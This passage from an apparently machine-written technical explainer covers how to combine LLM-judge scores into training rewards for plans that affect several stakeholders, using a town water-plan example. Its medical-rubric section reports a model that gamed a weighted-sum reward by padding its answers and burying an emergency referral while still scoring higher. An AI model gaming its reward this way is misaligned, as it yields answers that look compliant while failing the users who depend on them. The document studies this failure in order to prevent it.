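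Naming the groups that a real policy affects seems harder. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI policies with 12 broad categories of stakeholder. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a model names most of the right groups and few wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on earlier policies scored 0.62, at least 0.18 more than the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 did with only a prompt. Showing the larger models similar earlier policies raised their scores slightly but made them miss more of the affected groups. Newer large models may do better.

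A designer can also ask a model to represent stakeholders missing from a discussion. In *The Empty Chair* (2025), GPT-4o read a transcript of students discussing their university's sustainability policies and invented three people whose perspectives were absent. The prompt required at least one to have little interest in sustainability, which kept the model from adding only people who agreed with the students.

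The result can also change with how finely the list divides people. Suppose two thirds of residents have no garden and would score plan D at 0.8, while the gardeners would score it at 0.2. The average for residents is 0.6, as in the table, which hides the gardeners' loss. If the list counts gardeners as a separate group, plan D's lowest score is 0.2 instead of 0.6.

### Estimating how well a plan serves each group

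Training produces too many plans to ask people how each one would affect them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could stand in for lay people. It studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. A model rewrote a short story about one of these harms as if a set of policies were in force. A model with a different prompt then rated both versions for severity, number of people harmed and plausibility. The drop in the first two ratings measured how much harm the policies would prevent.

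To check the ratings, Barnett and colleagues had 109 people in the United States rate 18 stories. The ratings from OpenAI's o3-mini correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people harmed and 0.62 for plausibility. With so few stories, the true correlation for severity could be between about 0.5 and 0.9.

People barely agreed with each other, however. In a larger set of 234 stories, the average agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect. A model can still predict the average rating well, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. Each of the 18 stories had about 36 ratings. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.07, the reliability of an average of 36 is

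36 × 0.07 / (1 + 35 × 0.07) = 0.73

The model therefore predicts average opinion, which reveals very little about any one person's opinion. Barnett and colleagues found no consistent differences between demographic groups in these ratings, so an average was a reasonable target. An average would be a poor target for the town, because averaging a resident's and a farmer's opinions of plan A gives a result that matches neither. The ratings also measure how harmful a story seems to lay people, who may not know what pumping does to a stream.

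Predicting what particular people want is harder. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who had used a research assistant that tailors reports to its user. Model judges never predicted these users' satisfaction better than always guessing the most common answer would have.

Telling the judge to answer as a farmer may not help either. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human raters on how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. Without instructions about identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated raters. When told to judge as a member of a given group, the instruction-tuned models moved closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. The study covered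 gender, age, race and education, not occupations, but a prompt to "be a farmer" could produce a stereotype in the same way.

Concrete cases help a judge more than descriptions of the stakeholders do. When Le and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 detailed stakeholder profiles, its score for predicting who would gain or lose fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding labelled examples from earlier policies raised it to 0.72. For the farmers, the judge should therefore have their irrigation records, their own statements and reports of how farms fared in towns that already swap wastewater.

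### Rules for combining people's satisfaction

The table below shows how four rules score the plans. The product row shows the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which puts it on the same scale as the other rows.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average, residents count double | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Worst-off group | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
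| Product | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Plan C scores highest under every rule, so a council that only wanted to pick a plan wouldn't need to choose between the rules. The choice matters in training, which uses the other plans' scores too. If the four plans formed a GRPO group and this were the only criterion, scoring by the average would make plan B more likely and plan D less likely. Scoring by the worst-off stakeholder would make plan D more likely and give plan B an advantage of zero.

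**The average** has the best-known theoretical defence. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses widely accepted axioms to justify adding up people's utilities. This argument goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. He showed in 1955 that if individuals and society all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's preferences amount to a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) notes that adding scores also assumes they are comparable between people. For example, 0.1 must mean as much for a farmer as for the hospital.

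The main objection to using the average is that it ignores how welfare is distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a world where half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0, which counts as just as good as one where everybody has 0.5.

**A weighted average** can count larger or more vulnerable groups more heavily. Doubling the residents' weight raises plan A's score from 0.50 to 0.60 and plan B's from 0.70 to 0.75. The scores of plans C and D stay the same because those plans serve all groups equally. If the farmers and the hospital share the remaining weight equally, plan B scores higher than plan C when the residents have more than two thirds of the total weight.

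**The worst-off rule** protects the group with most to lose but doesn't count the effects on anyone else. Plan B serves residents and the hospital better than plan D, but ranks below it because the farmers get 0.5 instead of 0.6. The rule is also sensitive to errors by the judge. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of plan D's three equal scores will average about 0.52, while plan B's lowest will stay near 0.50. Plan D's average lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, so the errors will often reverse the order of the two plans.

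**The product** lies between the average and the worst-off rule. A given improvement raises it more when it goes to a badly served group. It also doesn't matter if the judge scores one group more generously than another, according to *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the judge halved the farmers' score on every plan, all four products would also halve, which changes neither the ranking nor the advantages in GRPO. But a single score of 0 makes the whole product 0, so a mistake about one group can give a good plan the lowest possible score.

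In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), selecting a training method by its product score worked well in one game and badly in another. In Clean Up, where several agents gather apples, the method selected for its total harvest produced 1,405 apples and had a product score of 65. The method selected for its product score produced almost as many apples, 1,353, but scored 270 because it divided them far more evenly. In Commons Harvest, selecting by the product score made the agents equal by reducing how much they produced.

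*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) compares the product of two parties' scores with their average as a training reward. The parties were the user, who wants good and short answers, and the language model, whose score covered answer quality, length and its reasoning. The reported 7.2% improvement in social welfare is weak evidence for the product, because social welfare was defined as the product's square root. The user's score is stronger evidence. It was higher with the product on all four sets of tasks, including mathematics, where it was 0.42 rather than 0.29. The average of the two scores was also higher on all four, even though the other model had been trained on that average. However, both parties benefit from a good answer, so the experiment hardly tests a conflict like the one between residents and farmers.

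The average, the product and the worst-off rule all belong to one family, the generalized means:

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + u_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

Here u is a group's score and n is the number of groups. The formula gives the average when p = 1, the product rule as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Plan D scores higher than plan B only when p is below about −4.7, so a council would have to care very strongly about the worst-off group to prefer the ban. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that the best policy can depend heavily on p. It proposes computing a small set of policies that includes a near-best one for every p up to 1, so that decision-makers can compare actual policies instead of debating the value of p.

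### When the judge chooses the weights

A judge that gives one overall score performs the last two steps at once, and nobody can see the weights it uses. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested whether these weights stay the same. They took five real requests for group travel plans and made versions with two, three, five and eight travellers. For each version they wrote a good, a medium and a poor plan, which gave 60 plans. They produced 55 rewordings of each plan, for example by changing the order of the travellers or moving the passage about the worst-off traveller. The itinerary, the prices and how well the plan met each person's needs stayed the same, so the score should not have changed.

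Discussing the stakeholders in a different order often changed the score. One weekend trip was for a photographer, a person who couldn't hike and a person with a tight schedule. Changing the order in which they were discussed raised the score from Gemini 3 Flash from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave scores from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders.

For good and medium plans, the variance between rewordings, averaged over three judges, rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. For poor plans it fell from 0.86 to 0.25, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. The rise isn't steady, since the variance with five travellers was 1.28. The judges also became less consistent on identical text, where the variance rose from 0.22 to 0.42, so rewording did not become more important relative to the judges' own randomness. The evidence is clearer for Gemini,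 which always gave identical text the same score. These are its variances for good and medium plans:

| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Checklist of yes-or-no questions | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Rubric with five general qualities | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Score per traveller, judge sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Score per traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

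The last two rows use the same scores for each traveller, so the difference between them comes only from the weights.

Zheng and colleagues explain the variance by writing the judge's overall score as

score = Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

where wᵢ is the intended weight of person i and uᵢ that person's true satisfaction. The errors are ηᵢ in the weight, δᵢ in the estimate of satisfaction and ε in the final score. If the three kinds of error are independent and average zero, the variance is

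Σ wᵢ² Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) + Var(ε)

plus a term for errors in weight and satisfaction that occur together. The first part shrinks if the judge estimates satisfaction better. The second part comes from drifting weights. If every weight drifts equally, with variance σ², it equals

n/(n − 1) · σ² · Σ (uᵢ − ū)²

where ū is the average satisfaction. Drifting weights therefore matter only when a plan serves people unequally. If the weights in the water example drift by 0.1, plan A's score drifts by about 0.07 and plan B's by about 0.03, while plans C and D don't move at all. Adding people makes the problem worse only if each weight keeps drifting by much the same amount, which isn't certain, because the weights themselves get smaller when more people share a total of 1.

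Drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in Gemini's scores. The rest came mainly from inconsistent estimates of satisfaction. But drifting weights had a large effect on some plans. In one plan for five people with satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6, one rewording led the judge to give more weight to the two least satisfied travellers, which lowered the total by 0.69. An error of that size can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. If judging errors of all kinds are as large as the real differences between eight plans, a plan one standard deviation above the average gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time.

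### Fixing the weights in advance

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, called DECOMPR, sets the weights from the request before the judge sees any plan. Ideally, a person's weight would depend on how much they sacrifice by joining the group, measured as the difference between the best plan for them alone and a joint plan. Calculating this would be expensive, so DECOMPR estimates how hard each person is to satisfy:

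1. A parser lists each traveller's strict requirements, preferences and conflicts with the others.
2. Fixed rules turn these into a difficulty score d, in which preferences and conflicts count for less than strict requirements.
3. Each person's weight is proportional to exp(d/τ), where a larger τ makes the weights more equal.
4. For each plan, the judge scores every traveller separately. Tools and programs check prices and strict requirements, and the judge handles softer preferences.
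5. A program multiplies the scores by the fixed weights and adds them up.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3, and a plan satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. With τ = 2, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the score falls to 0.55 because the traveller who is hardest to please has the most weight and is the least satisfied. The training experiments used τ = 5, which would make the weights more even, at 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32.

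With eight travellers, fixed weights reduced Gemini's variance from 0.96 to 0.75, about the same as equal weights. Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 6,000 travel requests, using four rewards, and tested it on 650 new tasks.

| Reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
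| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Training with the other three rewards made plans more useful on average but less fair, while training with DECOMPR improved both. DECOMPR's fairness lead over the overall score grew from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, as the theory would suggest, while its utility lead shrank from 11.2% to 5.8%. DECOMPR combines its weights with separate scoring and the use of tools, and no training run used the same scores with equal weights, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the weights.

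Giving more weight to people who are hard to satisfy is a value judgment, and people could exploit the weighting. If the farmers knew the formula, they could increase the weight given to their interests by submitting a long list of strict requirements.

Scoring each group in a separate run may also reduce accuracy. Le and colleagues tested three older models on 153 AI policies with 34 kinds of stakeholder. The models predicted gains and losses better, by 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, when one prompt covered all the stakeholders than when each stakeholder had its own prompt. Le and colleagues measured agreement with labels that a model had extracted from expert analyses, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured consistency, which doesn't show that a judge is right. The town can combine the two findings by having the judge score all three groups in one run and a program handle the weights.

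### Whose priorities the weights express

Language models' own priorities are a doubtful source of weights. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, using the same choices that earlier studies had given people. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They matched people's choices less reliably on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer of them.

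The models differed more from people when considerations conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. In cases that divided people, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and less to time on the waiting list. Similarly, a judge for the water plans could agree with the council that lost harvests and higher bills are both bad but weigh them differently.

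The models' choices also showed less disagreement than people's did. About 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' choices. People fairly often flipped a coin instead of choosing when they had that option, but most models almost never did.

Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,960 decisions by 132 people raised its accuracy in predicting their other decisions from 58% to 77%. The model also learned to flip a coin instead of choosing, but it did so mostly in cases where the person had made a choice. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. When there are only a few attributes to weigh, a short explicit rule fitted to people's choices can do as well as a fine-tuned language model, and those people can read the rule and object to it.

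In Barnett and colleagues' policy study, the choice of measures depended heavily on how the criteria were weighted. Lay people had proposed and ranked the candidate measures in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025). A search program looked for the best combination based on predicted reduction in harm, cost as estimated by experts, and public support. With equal weights, it chose one measure on average. When only the reduction in harm counted, it chose 11, often including some that the experts considered illegal or technically impossible.

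Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding such measures instead of giving them a high cost. They also suggest that experts rule out what can't be done and the public vote on what remains. In the town, the engineers could reject unworkable plans, and representatives of the residents, the farmers and the hospital could agree on the weights. They should agree on them before the model writes any plans, so that nobody can choose weights to make a favourite plan win.

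## Combining the scores into one reward

The judge has now scored the town's four plans on all four criteria:

| Plan | Effectiveness | Originality | Freedom from side effects | Impact on stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wells | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B: repairs and tariff | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C: wastewater swap | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D: watering ban | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

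Plan C scores highest or ties for highest on three of the four criteria, but it would close only 40% of the shortage. The designer has to decide how far its scores on the other criteria can make up for that. Letting high scores offset a low one is called compensation, and the rules for combining scores differ mainly in how much of it they allow.

### Adding the scores

A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others, however low, at a rate set by the weights. With equal weights, plan C wins with 0.75 and plan B gets 0.675. With weights of 0.5 for effectiveness, 0.1 for originality and 0.2 for each of the others, plan B wins with 0.70 and the other three plans all get 0.63.

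Compared with B, C scores 0.3 lower on effectiveness, a difference of 600 cubic metres of water a day, but 0.4 higher on originality and 0.1 higher on each of the other two criteria. C's combined score is therefore higher than B's under equal weights, but lower under the second set, where 0.1 of effectiveness counts as much as 0.5 of originality. If the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, C scores highest when the weight on effectiveness is below 0.40, B when it is between 0.40 and 0.625, and A when it is above 0.625.

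Plan C wins only if originality counts for its own sake. If originality had no weight and the other three criteria counted equally, B would beat C by 0.73 to 0.70. Giving originality a weight of about 0.08 is enough to put C ahead. A council that wants originality only as a way of finding better plans should therefore give it very little weight in the final reward.

A sum is justified if the worth of one criterion doesn't depend on the level of another. To test this, the designer could ask the council what an extra 0.1 of originality is worth in a plan that closes 90% of the shortage, and in one that closes 10%. If the answers differ, no set of weights represents the council's view. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, add that the objectives must be measurable and comparable, that they must stay the same across contexts, and that it must be legitimate to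 trade one for another.

Even when trading one criterion against another is legitimate, a weighted sum can't give the highest score to every balanced compromise, as Vamplew and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a fifth plan scores 0.54 on all four criteria, so its lowest score is higher than any other plan's lowest score. Plans A and C average 0.65, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 on the four criteria, all above 0.54, so at least one of them has a higher weighted sum than the fifth plan, whatever the weights.

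### Rules that limit compensation

The main alternatives are as follows, with s for a score, w for a weight and c for a threshold:

| Rule | Reward | Judgment it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σ wₖsₖ | Every loss has a price |
| Gate | Σ wₖsₖ if every gated score reaches its threshold, otherwise 0 | Some failures make everything else worthless |
| All-must-hold groups | Σ W_g × (1 if every item in group g holds, otherwise 0) | Related items are worth nothing separately |
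| Minimum | the lowest sₖ | A plan is only as good as its worst score |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K | Doubling any score is worth the same |
| Strict priority | compare s₁, and look at s₂ only in a tie | No gain lower down justifies any loss higher up |
| Limits | the highest s₁ among plans with sₖ ≥ cₖ on the other criteria | The other criteria only have to be good enough |

The next table gives the rewards for the water plans. The number in brackets is each plan's advantage if the four plans form one GRPO group. The gate applies a threshold of 0.5 to both effectiveness and freedom from side effects.

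| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.475 (−1.48) | 0.675 (+0.49) | 0.75 (+1.23) | 0.60 (−0.25) |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.63 (−0.58) | 0.70 (+1.73) | 0.63 (−0.58) | 0.63 (−0.58) |
| The same weights with the gate | 0 (−1.00) | 0.70 (+1.10) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.63 (+0.89) |
| Minimum | 0.2 (−1.34) | 0.5 (+1.34) | 0.4 (+0.45) | 0.3 (−0.45) |
| Product | 0.027 (−1.32) | 0.196 (+0.57) | 0.259 (+1.28) | 0.097 (−0.53) |

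**The gate** gives zero reward to any plan that closes less than half of the shortage or does too much damage. Plan B still has the highest reward, but the bigger change is to plan D, the watering bans. D's reward is the same as before, but training now makes watering bans more likely because the rewards for A and C have dropped to zero.

A gate turns small errors in a score into large errors in the reward. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, plan C will pass the effectiveness threshold about 16% of the time and plan D will fail it equally often. A strict gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If each answer has a 10% chance of passing, 43% of groups of eight will contain no passing answer, and all their rewards will be zero.

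**The minimum** also selects plan B, but for a questionable reason. Plans A, B and D all score lowest on originality, so the minimum ranks them by originality, although it is meant to protect the town from serious failures. The minimum makes sense only if a score of 0.3 is equally bad on every criterion, but an unoriginal plan is not nearly as bad as a dried-up stream.

**Multiplying the scores** puts plan C first, as equal weights do. Raising each score to the power of its weight before multiplying makes some criteria count more. With the second set of weights, this gives 0.55, 0.70, 0.59 and 0.61, so plan B wins again. For the town, the choice between C and B therefore depends more on the weights than on whether the program adds or multiplies.

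**All-must-hold groups** suit yes-or-no items that only work together. For example, naming a stream level at which pumping stops helps only if the plan also says how the town will measure that level. In large groups, judging errors can often make a correct answer fail. If a judge marks each item correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer will pass a group of ten items only about 60% of the time.

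**Limits** set a minimum score on every criterion except one, which is then maximized. If the council wants the most effective plan that scores at least 0.5 on side effects and on stakeholders, it chooses plan B. Raising the side-effects limit to 0.85 changes the choice to plan D. The limits can matter as much as weights, and somebody has to justify them too.

### How a weighted sum made medical answers worse

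In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub with a weighted sum as the reward. They used GRPO with eight answers per question, and a judge model marked each item on the checklist.

They then tested the model on two measures, both graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Rubric coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation, much like the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 critical behaviours that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these behaviours out of training.

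Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

Summing the scores rewarded this behaviour because each item adds a fixed amount, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may add as much to the reward as a reminder to drink water, which is very easy for the model to include.

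The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, changes how the items combine:

1. Before training, a language model sorts each question's checklist into two to five groups. In medicine, these follow the phases of a consultation: ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as one description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
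4. During training, the judge gives each group a single yes or no, and a program adds up the weights of the groups that pass.

In formula form, the reward is

reward = Σ W_g × Πᵢ qᵢ / Σ W_g

where W_g is the total weight of the items in group g, and qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with item i and 0 otherwise. If compliance with each item is independent, the value of making item i more likely is the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probabilities of all the other items in the group. Suppose a group has half the total weight and two other items. If the model meets each of those 90% of the time, the third item has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41. If it meets them only 20% of the time, the value is 0.02. Easy items therefore earn almost nothing until the hard items in their group are also in place.

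The researchers compared several rewards, with three training runs for each:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original items in all-must-hold groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating based on the original items | 34.9 | 36.7 |
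| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The fifth row best isolates the effect of the combining rule because the items were the same, word for word. Requiring them to be met jointly raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Neither shortening the answers by 42% nor changing the weights helped much. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-8B, which scored 29.5 on appropriateness after training with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

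The evidence for strict grouping itself is weaker. A single overall rating, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale. None of these rewards gives credit for an item by itself.

ProRubric also left the model well below its starting point on appropriateness. The program still adds up the groups, so extra material can earn reward, and answers still averaged 9,800 characters. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

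Supervised training on RubricHub's best answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than any of these rewards, and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. It lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it very little. Still, if good example answers exist, imitating them may be safer than using a clever rule to combine scores.

Adding a criterion can also help. The researchers added one item to every rubric to score whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The item covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, so some of this gain comes from training on what the test measures.

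Training with a weighted sum lowered the score on a separate set of four general criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The wording of the criteria also mattered in science, where grouping the original items recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten descriptions.

### Testing a reward before training

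The researchers could see the problem without training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that imitate bad habits, and measured the change in reward on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Original items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
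| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing an answer moves the reward by about one point, so a change of that size is weak evidence that an answer got better or worse. Under the weighted sum, an answer that lost its key advice but mentioned one extra medical term could still score about six points higher. Grouping removed the reward for mentioning terms, and the failure clauses penalized needless tests.

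Under either remedy, deleting the key advice did not lower the reward much, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that contained the advice, so deleting it could not lower their reward further. A designer should therefore run this test on good answers as well as typical ones.

The test is easy to run on the town's plans. An engineer could add to plan A a token wastewater scheme that supplies almost no water. If the judge mistook the scheme for a main measure, plan A's originality score would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and its equally weighted sum would rise from 0.475 to 0.65, above plan D's. With the gate, plan A would still get 0. The engineer could also delete the pumping limit from a good plan and check that this lowers the reward by more than any token addition raises it.

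### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A criterion influences training only to the extent that its scores differ within a group. Across the four water plans, the originality scores have a standard deviation of 0.27, and the stakeholder scores 0.11. With equal weights, originality therefore has about 2.4 times as much influence on the advantages. This may be reasonable if the plans really differ more in originality, but it can also happen because the judge uses a wider range of scores for that criterion.

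In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem caused by the judge's confidence. Their judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". A criterion's reward gain, Δ, is the average score of answers that truly meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion with a nominal weight of 1/K has an actual influence of Δ/K, so the criteria on which the judge is most confident have the most influence on the reward.

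For example, plan X meets the items on farms and household bills but exceeds the budget, while plan Y meets only the budget item:

| | Budget | Farms | Bills | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | −10 | +3 | +2 | −1.67 |
| Plan Y | +10 | −3 | −2 | +1.67 |

Plan Y wins, although it meets one item and X meets two. The judge is simply surer about budgets than about fairness.

Fan and colleagues split the difference between the rewards of two answers i and j into three parts:

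Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

- B = Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K is the difference if every criterion had the average gain Δ̄. S is the number of criteria an answer truly meets.
- G = (1/K) Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ) is the effect of unequal gains. Y is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.
- E is the rest, which comes from scores that lie above or below the judge's usual score for a met or unmet criterion.

In the example, the gains are 20, 6 and 4, which average 10. B is +3.33 in favour of X, G is −6.67 and E is zero, so the total is −3.33.

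When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the ranking usually got worse, even though they used the true labels, which a designer wouldn't normally have. On the dataset PointRubric, the share of groups in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling removes G but enlarges some of the errors in E. Suppose the judge's scores have a typical error of 4 on two criteria, one with a gain of 20 and the other with a gain of 4. Dividing each score by its gain reduces the first error to 0.2 but leaves the second at 1, which is as large as the whole difference between meeting the criterion and failing it.

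Unequal gains can also help when the better answer happens to meet the criteria with large gains. The original scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

Their own remedy is to cap extreme scores:

1. Pool all the scores in the group, across answers and criteria.
2. Split them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median.
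3. Raise any score below the low median to that median, and lower any score above the high median to that one.
4. Average the results as usual.

In the example, the medians are −3 and +3. Plan X's scores become −3, +3 and +2, which average +0.67, and plan Y's average becomes −0.67. The right plan now has the higher average, and the judge's milder scores are unchanged.

On PointRubric, capping raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised it to 84.9% without any capping. A better judge is therefore the first thing to try for a designer who can run one. On a separate part of the dataset, capping was slightly worse than the raw scores with the stronger judge, at 81.0% against 81.6%.

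Capping had a larger effect on training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, and its WritingBench result rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with capped scores. All three training runs with capping improved the result by at least 8.6 points, but they cover only one model and one kind of task.

The dataset's official importance weights improved the ranking in only four of ten comparisons. This is weak evidence about importance weights in general, because the "correct" order was based on how many criteria each answer met, with every criterion counted equally. A council that cares twice as much about farms as about bills would want a different order.

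### Gates, dependency graphs and shifting weights

A gate can apply to individual items as well as whole criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. They mark each rubric item as essential or additional. The reward is the usual weighted sum, but it drops to zero in either of two cases:

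- at least one essential item scores below 0.5
- at least two essential items score from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1

An answer can therefore be slightly wrong on at most one essential point. A separate gate sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition.

The model averaged 73.5 across 15 tests before training. Depending on the training data, it averaged between 76.4 and 77.4 after training with a check of only the final answer, and between 77.7 and 78.2 after training with the full method. The gate may account for little of the gain, because the full method also uses programs to verify many items and stretches the scores within each group.

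A rule like this would be too strict for the town. If effectiveness and side effects were both essential, every plan would get zero, because plans A and C would each fail one of them and plans B and D would score below 1 on both. The second condition works better for items that an answer can satisfy completely.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, replace the gate with a gradual discount. They point out that some items deserve credit only if others hold. An answer shouldn't earn much for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for a missing medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric before training. The score of item i then becomes

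qᵢ = pᵢ × Πⱼ (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

where pᵢ is the judge's score and the product runs over the items j on which i depends. λ is the share of the credit that survives if item j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if item i doesn't apply at all without j.

Suppose the council decides that originality depends strongly on effectiveness. Plan C's originality score becomes 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.47, and plan B's becomes 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.38. With equal weights, plan B beats plan C by 0.645 to 0.642. With a weak dependency, plan C still wins by 0.70 to 0.66. Choosing λ is another judgment about how much a novel but inadequate plan is worth.

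Lv and colleagues trained two models with three combining rules and averaged their scores over tests of medical, writing and legal tasks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

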